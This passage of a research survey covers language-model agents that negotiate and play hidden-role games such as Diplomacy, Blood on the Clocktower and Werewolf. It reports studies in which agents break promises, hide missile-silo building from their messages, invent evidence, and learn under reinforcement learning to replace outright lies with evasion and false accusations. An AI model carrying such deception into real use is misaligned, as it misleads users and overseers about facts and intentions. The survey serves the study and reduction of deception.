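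GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. After apologising for exploiting a cooperative partner, they nearly always cooperated, but the partner cooperated only 66 per cent of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46 per cent with Gemini. Mistral also apologised when it was the victim. In all 30 such trials without earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected.

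The models did not always do what they had proposed. In one trial Mistral wrote, "Let's cooperate next round", and both copies defected. In another, Claude suggested that both choose the cooperative option, then defected while its partner cooperated. These broken commitments may not have been lies. Claude and Mistral sometimes recommended the defecting option as the cooperative one, so they may have misread the payoffs or confused the two options.

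In a second experiment with 480 of the records, a model could back its apology with compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points. The table shows what happened after a model had exploited its partner, with 30 trials for each model. The last three columns cover only trials with compensation.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
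|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's results give the best hint that paying compensation helps. In the 22 trials where it apologised without paying, it always cooperated, but its partner defected in 18. Claude's results suggest otherwise, since both copies cooperated in 9 of its 16 trials without compensation. The models chose when to pay, so neither comparison shows the effect of paying.

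The test also made it hard for any apology to work. The models believed that the game would continue, but each trial ended after one more move, so nobody could punish a false apology, and a partner could not learn over several rounds whether the apologiser had changed.

### What each way of securing cooperation needs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played four games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved.

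| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | A longer record that players can interpret |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 32% | A reliable record, and new partners who act on it |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | Visible moves and a likely next round |
| A mediator that moves for the players | 70% | Players willing to hand over their moves |
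| Contracts with payments | 80% | Somebody to enforce the payments |

Enforcement works by changing the payoffs. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes any defector transfer 2 points to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the other player does.

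Repeated play can sustain an agreement without an outside enforcer if another round is likely enough. Let δ be the probability of another round, and suppose that a single defection ends cooperation for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. The experiments used 0.8, but even then cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two players who both expect defection have no reason to stop defecting.

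Averages over the six models also understate how much repetition can achieve. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the best-scoring models, the share of the gain achieved under repetition rose from 59 to 99 per cent, apparently because the weaker models had been limiting cooperation.

Reputation worked poorly, although the researchers proved that it could support full cooperation in theory. The models punished partners that had just defected, but they didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, so a good reputation was worth little.

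Repeated play can also make players honest without making them cooperate. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models share a restaurant bill over ten rounds, with each model announcing its order before placing it. Each model does best by ordering the expensive meal, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. In groups that mixed Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2, the models began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive meals. Trust scores rose, while payoffs stayed the same.

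Talk alone is most useful when players would want to keep an agreement if they expected the others to keep it. If a player could gain by breaking the agreement, there also needs to be a consequence for doing so. In full-press Diplomacy, everyone sees the orders after each turn, and a betrayed player can retaliate for the rest of the game. This threat weakens near the end, when the victim has few turns or few units left, and an anonymous player doesn't carry a bad reputation into the next game.

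An agent also has to notice a breach before it can punish it. Under a formal contract, it only has to check whether a move was in the permitted set, but with free text it first has to work out what the other player agreed to. The best detector that Kulkarni and colleagues built missed more than half of the agreements in human games. An agent that relies on such a detector will overlook many betrayals and sometimes punish an ally that promised nothing.

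## Using one language model for both talk and moves

The language models in those cooperation experiments both wrote the messages and chose the moves. Most recent agents for larger games work the same way. Cicero paired a planner with a language model trained on Diplomacy, but developers now tend to use one general-purpose model and describe the game in a prompt.

A program called a harness connects the model to the game. On each turn, it sends the model the rules, the position, the model's own notes and the latest messages. The model reasons privately, writes its messages and then chooses a move, which the harness submits if the rules allow it. The harness often asks for messages and moves in separate requests, and the model retains nothing between them. A promise can therefore affect the move only through text that the harness includes in the later request.

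### One turn of full-press Diplomacy

The harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* lets any language model play full-press Diplomacy without training on the game. A model playing Germany, for example, has standing instructions to win 18 supply centres, expand aggressively and avoid leaving units where they are.

The harness lists every unit and supply centre for the model, along with the orders from earlier turns and the legal orders for this one. It adds the model's goals, its private diary and its rating of every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. Software also calculates the shortest paths to the nearest foreign units and to centres that Germany could capture, so the model doesn't have to work them out from the map.

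The players then negotiate, for three rounds per turn in the benchmark games. All seven write at the same time, and each can message any number of the others. Cicero planned its moves before writing messages, but the players here aren't prompted to plan first. Germany may therefore offer to support Austria into Bohemia before writing down what its own army in Munich will do, though goals and diary entries from earlier turns may guide the offer.

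After the messages, the harness requests a summary with a field called "intent", in which the model states its plans for the turn and whether it means to keep its agreements. This is the first time in the turn that the model has to write down a plan. No program compares the plan with the messages or the final orders.

The published prompts conflict on whether the model sees more than its summary of the negotiations when it chooses its orders. According to the summary prompt, it will not see the full negotiation log, but the template that describes the position has a space for the round's messages. If the log is missing, the model will probably choose orders without accounting for any promise it left out of the summary.

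Finally, the model reasons about its orders and writes them in a fixed format. If it takes more than 30 seconds or writes something malformed or illegal, the harness tries again and eventually makes the unit hold. The list of legal orders covers Germany's own moves and support for its own units, but not support for other powers' units. To keep its promise to Austria, the model has to compose this order unaided:

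`A MUN S A VIE - BOH`

The order is for the army in Munich to support the Vienna army's move to Bohemia. A mistake in writing it breaks the promise just as a betrayal would. Promises of support were among those the models in the study broke most often, and such mistakes may be part of the reason.

### How this compares with a separate planner

A planner like Cicero's searches among valid orders, but general-purpose models write their own, and in the Diplomacy harness the game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of them. Most models made more of these errors per turn as they gained units, although OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro hardly did. A harness can prevent some errors by offering the model only the actions available at that moment, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes for the hidden-role game Blood on the Clocktower. This is easier when a model is choosing whom to accuse than when it is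 ordering ten armies. An order can also be legal but useless, such as support for a move that the ally never makes.

A single model can draw on the whole conversation when it chooses a move, if the harness includes that conversation in the prompt. The conversation covers threats, questions and promises about later years, which Cicero's intents left out. The model can also plan a lie and maintain it, which Cicero's designers tried to prevent. But nothing forces its orders to match its messages, and no value function estimates whether a deal is worth making.

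In one game from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, agreed to give Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. On the next turn Russia took Constantinople and moved on Ankara, and by autumn 1905 Turkey had no centres left. Cicero's value function led it to refuse a similar request over Kiel and Holland. Both examples are single games chosen by the developers, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how often it matters.

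Unlike Cicero, a prompted model needs no human game records or self-play, but every message and move costs money. Twenty benchmark games of Diplomacy cost $15 (about 75 cents a game) with Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and $250 (about $12.50 a game) with o3.

A prompted model is much easier to move to a new game, because a developer only has to write a new harness. Playing well can take more work. With the original prompts, 58.9 per cent of Mistral-Small's orders in Diplomacy told a unit to hold. More aggressive prompts, one of which included the line "nearly every hold is a wasted turn", eventually cut this to 24.1 per cent. Devstral-Small, a similar model playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompts and nine of ten with the most aggressive ones, so some of the strategy still came from people who knew the game.

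The developers of Clocktower Radio report a similar result. After they made each model show that it had considered several possible explanations of what had happened in the game, play improved significantly across models, even among those that already reasoned privately.

A prompted model is also easier to interpret than a planner, at least on the surface, because it produces explanations in English, whereas Cicero's planner produced probabilities and expected scores. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf test that pairs every public message with the speaker's private thoughts. GPT-5 was the strongest player. The test can also record how players intend to vote before and after each message, which shows who persuaded whom.

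The Diplomacy harness can also replay a single turn 30 to 120 times with a different prompt, using about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need. This makes it practical to test whether a particular instruction or message changes the orders.

### How well prompted models play

The Diplomacy benchmark's score is the sum of the years a player survives, its supply centres and a bonus for winning early. Playing France against six copies of Devstral-Small, o3 averaged 41.2 points over 20 games, Kimi-K2 40.6 and Google's small Gemma 3 model 29.4. If years are counted from 1900, surviving until the final year, 1925, earns 25 points. Gemma 3 would then have finished with about four centres, one more than France has at the start. These models date from 2025, and the benchmark included no human players.

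More recently, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had language models play Blood on the Clocktower (*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, 2026). The game resembles Werewolf but gives every player a role with its own power. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills somebody each night. The good players try to work out who the Demon is and vote to execute it.

Patel based the ratings on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap that corresponds to winning about 92 per cent of games. Patel spent roughly $20,000 on the project, including building the harness, or about $52 per rated game.

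In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives a hint about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

Harper made the accusation, and the good players voted to execute Alex. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the true role of anyone the town executes, then announced that Alex had been the Baron. The good players concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player and survived to the end, and the evil team won.

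Anybody can claim to be the Investigator, so the claim alone gave other players little reason to believe it. The evil team made it believable by giving up one of its players and relying on an honest opponent to confirm the story. The lie, the accusation and the vote each depended on the others. Cicero's intents could not represent a false identity or what a third player would later deduce.

In another of Patel's games, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The town had cornered the Demon, and one evil player realised that it would inherit the Demon's role if the Demon died. It voted for the execution and proposed that, if the game continued afterwards, the town should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and the evil team wins if the Saint is executed. The Saint accepted the deal, and the Demon used its last words to support the argument.

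Patel nevertheless finds that current models are limited in reasoning and in planning over a long game. The format may also make them seem better at teamwork than they are. Alex could count on Harper to understand the sacrifice partly because both were copies of Astra, and a human teammate or a different model might not have understood it.

A single rating also combines two skills, lying and detecting lies. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language summary of Patel's results, reports that OpenAI's lead came from playing good, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly level at playing evil. On the Clocktower Radio leaderboard, two models with almost identical ratings also had different strengths. Kimi K2.6, rated 1747, won 76 per cent of its games as good and 74 per cent as evil. MiMo-V2.5-Pro,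 rated 1743, won 88 per cent as good and 58 per cent as evil. Each rating had a margin of error of about 100 points.

### Turning agreed terms into moves

Players in Clocktower can agree on anything, but the game software doesn't enforce their agreements. Two strategy benchmarks from 2026 include formal agreements that change what happens next in the game.

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 two-player matches on a small map. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro 3.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each side tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb, and sees only the area near its own units and buildings. On each turn a model can take three actions, send a message and make a formal offer. The models sent 1,804 messages but rarely agreed on anything.

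| Offer | Made | Accepted | Effect if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | 46 | 3 | No ordinary attacks for three turns |
| Peace | 14 | 1 | The match ends in a draw |
| Ultimatum | 59 | 3 | The recipient surrenders |

The scoring explains much of this. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1, surrender to an ultimatum half a point, and defeat nothing. A player with an even chance of winning expects 1.5 points from fighting on, so it should refuse peace. Ignoring later draws, a player should accept peace only when its chance of winning falls below a third, and surrender only when it falls below a sixth. A ceasefire is also risky because it stops tanks but not the bomb, so it can protect an opponent that is about to launch. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that the models negotiate badly.

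The only accepted peace offer depended on a message. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had a working silo and 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, but it had only 24. GLM 5.2, which had 11, found the threat credible and agreed to the draw. DeepSeek may have bluffed or miscounted, but GLM 5.2 couldn't check because each side's uranium is secret.

Ricci also compared messages with the actions that accompanied them. When models built tanks, their messages mentioned it 41 per cent of the time, but when they built a missile silo, only 14 per cent of the messages mentioned anything nuclear. Another 36 per cent were calm remarks, often about the economy. This looks like concealment, although Ricci notes that a model might just have failed to mention the silo. The counts also rely on keyword lists, which miss indirect wording.

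The move itself can also fail. The game rejected 295 of the 5,258 actions, or 5.6 per cent. The rejection rate ranged from 1.1 per cent for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 8.6 per cent for Grok 4.3. In about 58 per cent of the rejected actions, the model had lost track of the hidden board; for example, it gave orders to a unit it no longer had. A model that makes such mistakes could sincerely offer a move it cannot carry out.

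In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), language models represent six countries that bargain over tariffs and over each supplier's share of an importer's trade. When two countries sign a deal, software converts it into a fixed form that lists the parties, product, direction, kind of term, size and duration. The software also checks that the trade route exists and the shares are feasible. If a term fails these checks, the software records it, but the term has no effect.

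A valid deal also affects countries that took no part in it. Suppose an importer buys 40 per cent of its cobalt from one country and 60 per cent from another, then grants a third country a 30 per cent share. The first two suppliers must split the remaining 70 per cent in the old proportions, so their shares fall to 28 and 42 per cent.

The goods may still not all arrive. If the new supplier can export 100 units but owes 90 and 60 to two customers with equal priority, the software cuts both deliveries by a third, to 60 and 40. Even full delivery can hurt the importer by worsening its trade balance. The models receive these results only after the quarter ends, mixed with the effects of other deals.

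Kong and colleagues score each country by an index of growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and critical supplies. An agent that was simply prompted to reason step by step had an agreement rate of 75 per cent but a final score of only 57.1. The researchers' agent, TACTIC, scored 68.8.

TACTIC restores part of Cicero's structure. One language model does both the planning and the talking, but in separate steps. TACTIC first plans from its observations, its memory of past deals and a profile of the other country, then writes messages to carry out the plan. Software checks that a deal is feasible before TACTIC signs it. After each round of deliveries, TACTIC compares the deals it signed with what it received and records a lesson.

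Over 20 successive games, TACTIC's final score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that carried no lessons from one game to the next reached 65.2, so learning from results evidently helped. It is harder to tell how much the separate planning step contributed, because TACTIC also adds memory, profiles and checks.

### When stated beliefs and moves disagree

Prompted agents often write down what they believe, in a diary entry or a list of suspects. A language model can state a belief and then act as if it believed something else, so the written belief may not be the prediction behind the move. In Cicero, by contrast, the move did follow from the prediction.

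In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three open-weight models on five small card, dice and board games. The models came from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 12 to 14 billion parameters. At each decision, the researchers first asked the model for a move. They then separately asked it how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden states was, without showing it the move it had chosen.

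Kuhn poker, one of the five games, shows how a move can contradict a belief. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose a model holds the queen and each player has put 1 chip in the pot. The opponent bets another chip, and the model gives an 80 per cent chance that the opponent holds the jack. Calling the bet wins 3 chips if the opponent has the jack and loses 1 if it has the king, for an average gain of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 chips. Folding gains nothing, so it would be inconsistent with the model's estimate.

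Across the games, the models chose a best response to their stated beliefs 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for random choice. In some situations, a model made the same move whatever information it was given. Where its moves did vary with that information, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it. The beliefs were also often wrong, but this doesn't explain the mismatch, because the researchers scored each move against the model's stated belief.

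The two requests described the opponent differently, and a model may have acted on a belief that it didn't report, so Kingston and colleagues don't conclude that the models ignored their real beliefs. Whatever its cause, the mismatch is a problem for anyone using an agent's statements to predict its moves.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a simple maze with a key and a locked door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway.

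The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They used both to calculate how much less valuable each move was than the best move under the same beliefs. Reasoning before the move reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268 on the researchers' scale. The estimated beliefs also became less certain, so the improvement did not come from greater certainty about the maze.

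Okcu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. Its choice typically settled about halfway through. When a choice eventually appeared in the reasoning, the model had almost always settled on it earlier, typically by about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The reasoning still affected the choice. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow it.

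Neither study involved negotiation, and both used models much smaller than the strongest Clocktower players, so the size of the gap in those stronger models is unknown. The second study suggests that it matters whether a harness puts the statement before or after the move. The Diplomacy harness requests an intent before the orders and can pass it on through the diary, so the text can influence the move. In the card games, the model states its belief only after it moves, so the statement cannot influence that move.

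## Training talk and moves together by reinforcement learning

A prompted agent can keep notes on past games, as TACTIC does, but its language model stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model. The agent plays many games, receives a reward based on each result, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that preceded good results. Cicero's designers trained its moves this way but not its messages. Other researchers have trained both together.

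### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is an early example from Facebook. In its game, two players chat about how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but they can't both get all 10. Once one player declares a deal, each separately enters the split it thinks they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero.

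The researchers first trained a small neural network on 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. They then made it negotiate with a fixed copy of itself and learn from the scores. If the agent scores *r* and its average so far is μ, a word it wrote at position *t* in a dialogue of length *T* receives the credit

γ^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − μ), with γ = 0.95.

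If the score is 8 and the average is 6, the final word gets a credit of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 0.7. Training makes words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely.

When both agents learned, their language drifted away from human language, because the score did not reward them for using English. The researchers therefore kept the partner fixed and trained the agent on human dialogues again after every four updates from scores.

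Lewis and colleagues also had the agent plan its messages. Before each turn, it wrote 10 possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average score. It could simulate the conversation because it had learned to predict both players' words. The researchers note that the network would rarely write a deceptive message by imitation, since the people it learned from were generally honest, but that such a message can still have the highest expected score.

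| Agent | Score against imitation model | Score against people | People's score | Talks with people ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

Reinforcement learning helped a lot against the simulated partner but not against people. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The simulated partner, an imitation model, often gave in to this, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

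The agents also pretended to want items that were worthless to them. In one dialogue, an agent that valued only the two hats first offered the ball in return for everything else, including four books. When the other player refused, it conceded the books, kept the hats and scored 10. Lewis and colleagues call this deception and point out that nobody programmed it. They found numerous cases but did not report how often it happened before and after training, so the agents may have learned some of it from people.

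In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI. They had two copies play 500 games, trained the model on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. The model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Its vocabulary shrank, but people could still negotiate with it even though both copies had changed together.

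Most of this improvement was in basic competence. Only 13 per cent of games with people ended in a valid deal before training, compared with 77 per cent afterwards. The researchers saw no sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics. When they changed the scoring so that one player's gain was the other's loss, training did not improve the model's results against GPT-4.

### Separating strategy from wording

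He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, prevented drift by using reinforcement learning to train their agent's strategy but not its wording. The agent has three parts. A parser reduces each message to a coarse dialogue act, so "How about 150?" becomes `propose(150)`. A manager, the only part that reinforcement learning changes, chooses the next act, such as `counter(245)`, from fewer than ten types. A generator then finds a sentence that a person used for that purpose in a similar conversation and fills in the new price. Cicero later separated strategy from wording in a similar way, but its intents were moves rather than dialogue acts.

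The researchers tested the idea on Deal or No Deal and on haggling over goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist. When they trained a word-by-word agent to get the best price, three sentences made up 82 per cent of what it said. People rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.8 for the agent trained on dialogue acts and 4.3 for other people.

But the new design did not fix the strategy. The act-based agent learned to insist on its price and reached a deal in only 22 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 84 per cent for the same design trained by imitation alone. The reinforcement-trained agent had practised against a simulated partner that gave in after a few refusals. He and colleagues got better results by combining imitation with hand-written rules, such as splitting the difference. That version reached a deal 75 per cent of the time and got better prices than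 imitation alone.

### One result for many choices

Hidden-role games make it harder to learn from results. A game of Werewolf has many messages and votes but only one outcome. If the village wins, a simple win-or-lose reward reinforces everything the villagers did, including a mistaken accusation against another villager. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Luck averages out only over many games. Suppose a certain kind of message raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. A researcher would need about 5,000 games with the message and 5,000 without it to distinguish that effect from chance with reasonable confidence.

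*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes the training problem smaller by limiting the agent's choices. At each decision, a language model predicts the other players' roles and generates three different candidates for the agent's next statement, vote or night action. A small separate network assigns each candidate a probability, and the agent samples one according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning trains only this network and leaves the language model unchanged, so training can't make its language drift from ordinary usage.

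The network learns to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. A win adds 100 points and a loss subtracts 100. Smaller rewards for actions, but not for messages, give earlier feedback. The Doctor gets 5 points for saving a victim, the Seer gets 2 for finding a werewolf, and a villager gains 1 for a right vote and loses 1 for a wrong one.

The trained network corrected some of the language model's biases. On the first night, the Doctor's best move is to protect itself, since anyone else might be a werewolf. The language model alone did this 62 per cent of the time, while the trained agent did it 94 per cent of the time. In games with six people, the agent won 52 per cent of games overall, the same as a human player in its place, while an agent without the network won 42 per cent. The margins of error were 6 to 8 percentage points.

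The network's choice of statements seems to have mattered less than its choice of votes and night actions. When Xu and colleagues let the language model pick the statements and kept the network for everything else, the win rate fell from 70 to 66 per cent for werewolves and from 30 to 28 per cent for villagers, though both drops could be due to chance.

### Rewarding what players come to believe

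Another solution is to reward each message for its immediate effect. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simplified text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Before the discussion and after each message, the software queries every living crewmate on how it would vote and records the probabilities.

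These answers train two skills. For listening, each crewmate tries to minimise −log π(*q*), where π(*q*) is the probability it gives to the true impostor, *q*. For speaking, the crewmate that has just sent a message receives

*B*(after) − *B*(before),

where *B* is the sum of π(*q*) over all living crewmates. If three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, *B* rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. The full objective adds the reward for winning and a penalty for straying from the original language model. Impostors train with the speaking reward reversed, so they gain when suspicion moves away from the truth.

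Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which ended up voting almost at random. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

Drift was a problem here too. When the penalty for straying was too weak, the agents produced random text. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game until the impostor adapted. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed during training.

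### Rewarding only wins

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the dialogue acts, returned to plain win-or-lose rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on three hidden-role games (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider) and kept three others for testing (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon).

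The model first imitated the turns of three stronger models in 292 games that they had won. It then played one seat, with fixed copies of itself as teammates and the larger Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. Each starting position was played out eight times. The credit for playthrough *i* was

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

If the model won two of the eight games, every message and move in those two games received a credit of about +1.7, and every one in the six losses received about −0.6. Comparing games with the same starting position removed some of the luck, but a foolish message in a won game still received the same credit as a clever one. The training relied on a large number of games to compensate, with 288 per update and about 52,000 over 180 updates.

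| Qwen3-4B | Wins on trained games | Wins on new games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Prompted with a strategy guide | 42% | 43% |
| After imitating winners | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 reinforcement updates | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 reinforcement updates | 86% | 45% |

GPT-5 wrote the strategy guides from records of the model's games, and the guides added about 6 points on average across the six games. Reinforcement learning added far more, including for a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model, which both passed 80 per cent on the games used in training.

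The result on new games is less certain. The researchers chose the 180-update version because it did best on those same games. When they repeated the full run, its score on the new games fell to 38 per cent at 180 updates, no better than the untrained model. Ten lighter runs, with no version selected this way, averaged 46 per cent, so a gain of about 7 points is probably a better estimate than 15. All the new games were also hidden-role games, and no people took part.

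Training a single seat worked best. When one model learned to play every seat on both teams, its output collapsed after about 90 updates.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had much less success with win-or-lose rewards than He and colleagues did. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, their agents' results were mostly erratic across six games. In Werewolf, for example, the win rate peaked at about 88 per cent and ended at 38. The model from He's team had first imitated winners, which may explain part of the difference, but neither study tested this.

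In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Avalon, the Assassin did improve steadily. The evil team can still win a lost game if its Assassin correctly names Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. The Assassin's result therefore depends heavily on one guess, which makes credit easier to assign. The Assassin also learned to say very little before guessing.

### What the rewards teach about honesty

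He and colleagues' majority players learned to work together when they were rewarded for winning. In the games used for training, the share of their votes cast against a hidden opponent rose from 63 per cent after imitation learning to 82 per cent after reinforcement learning. In new games, it rose from 47 to 64 per cent. Seers in Werewolves also more often revealed what they had learned. Some of the coordination was crude. In one game, three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word, and all four then voted out a werewolf.

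Unlike Lewis, Xu, Sarkar and their colleagues, the researchers also measured honesty before and after training. A language model that knew every player's role labelled the hidden players' speeches. The researchers also ran AI-LieDar, a separate test in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news, such as a product's faulty zip.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
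|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden player states a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Hidden player accuses a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| AI-LieDar: outright lie | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| AI-LieDar: partial lie | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| AI-LieDar: truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |

The first row leaves out Undercover, where hidden players often copied descriptions of a word they didn't have. He et al. conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the agents deceive rather than how much. Other players can check a false claim about a past vote, but they can't easily disprove a suspicion. Accusing someone the speaker knows is innocent is still a lie, so that row's falling numbers don't mean the agents became more honest. In AI-LieDar, imitation made the model more truthful, while reinforcement learning mostly replaced outright lies with evasion and concealment.

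Rewards for changing beliefs can encourage deception more directly. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) describes a method that rewards a message for making a fixed listener model more likely to give the desired response. The reward does not depend on whether the message is true. Zhang and colleagues trained the Minion, a werewolf ally in One Night Werewolf, to draw votes towards a player who was not the werewolf. With one Qwen model, the share of votes for the Minion's chosen target rose by about 12 percentage points.

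Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward depends on who the impostor really is, but not on whether the speaker's evidence is true. A crewmate that invents a sighting of the real impostor gets the same reward as one that reports a real sighting, if both are equally convincing. The trained crewmates often made up evidence, although the researchers didn't measure how often.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose measuring deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has one. A lie that raises this to 90 per cent and an honest answer that lowers it to 10 per cent both move the belief by 40 points, but the lie leaves the buyer 90 points from the truth and the honest answer only 10. This measure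 agreed with people's judgements of deception better than the others they compared. Training models with a reward based on it reduced deception by 77.6 per cent compared with other instruction-tuned models.

The method needs a list of the relevant facts and an estimate of what the listener believes, which Abdulhai and colleagues got from another language model. Game software records every role and position, so it could supply the facts and penalise invented sightings as well as false accusations. Such training would suit crewmates and villagers, but a werewolf can hardly win without giving the other players false beliefs.

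## Testing whether the messages help the agent win or persuade

Most of the training experiments above judged an agent by how often it won or how much it scored. For an agent that both talks and moves, these measures mix two skills. Strong moves can make up for poor messages, so an agent could beat weaker planners without persuading anyone. When Bakhtin and colleagues ran simulated games in which Cicero sent no messages, it still averaged a score of 13.7 per cent against six talking imitation agents, close to the 14.3 per cent that equally good players would average.

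### Cicero's league result

Cicero's best-known result does not show whether its messages helped it win. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent in 40 league games between August and October 2022, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. The seven scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. A fairer benchmark is 14.3 per cent, the average across all seven players.

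Cicero ranked fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It ranked tenth among all 83 participants, but six of the nine players above it had played only one game.

These results are strong, but no silent version of Cicero played in the league, so we can't tell from them how much the messages contributed. Weaknesses in its conversation may also have gone unnoticed because turns lasted five minutes and the players weren't told that a program was in their game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes pass as human ones.

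The closest thing to a test of Cicero without messages is a comparison between its final orders and those it would have given before each turn's conversations. Talk raised the number of supports that matched another player's move. It also raised the number of supports that changed the outcome of a turn from 1.1 to 1.5 per game, compared with 1.7 for human players. So talk helped Cicero coordinate, but the comparison doesn't measure how many points that coordination was worth.

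### Taking the messages away

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the effect of messages more directly in simulated games, comparing the complete Cicero with a version that sent no messages and one that also ignored incoming messages when planning.

| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | |
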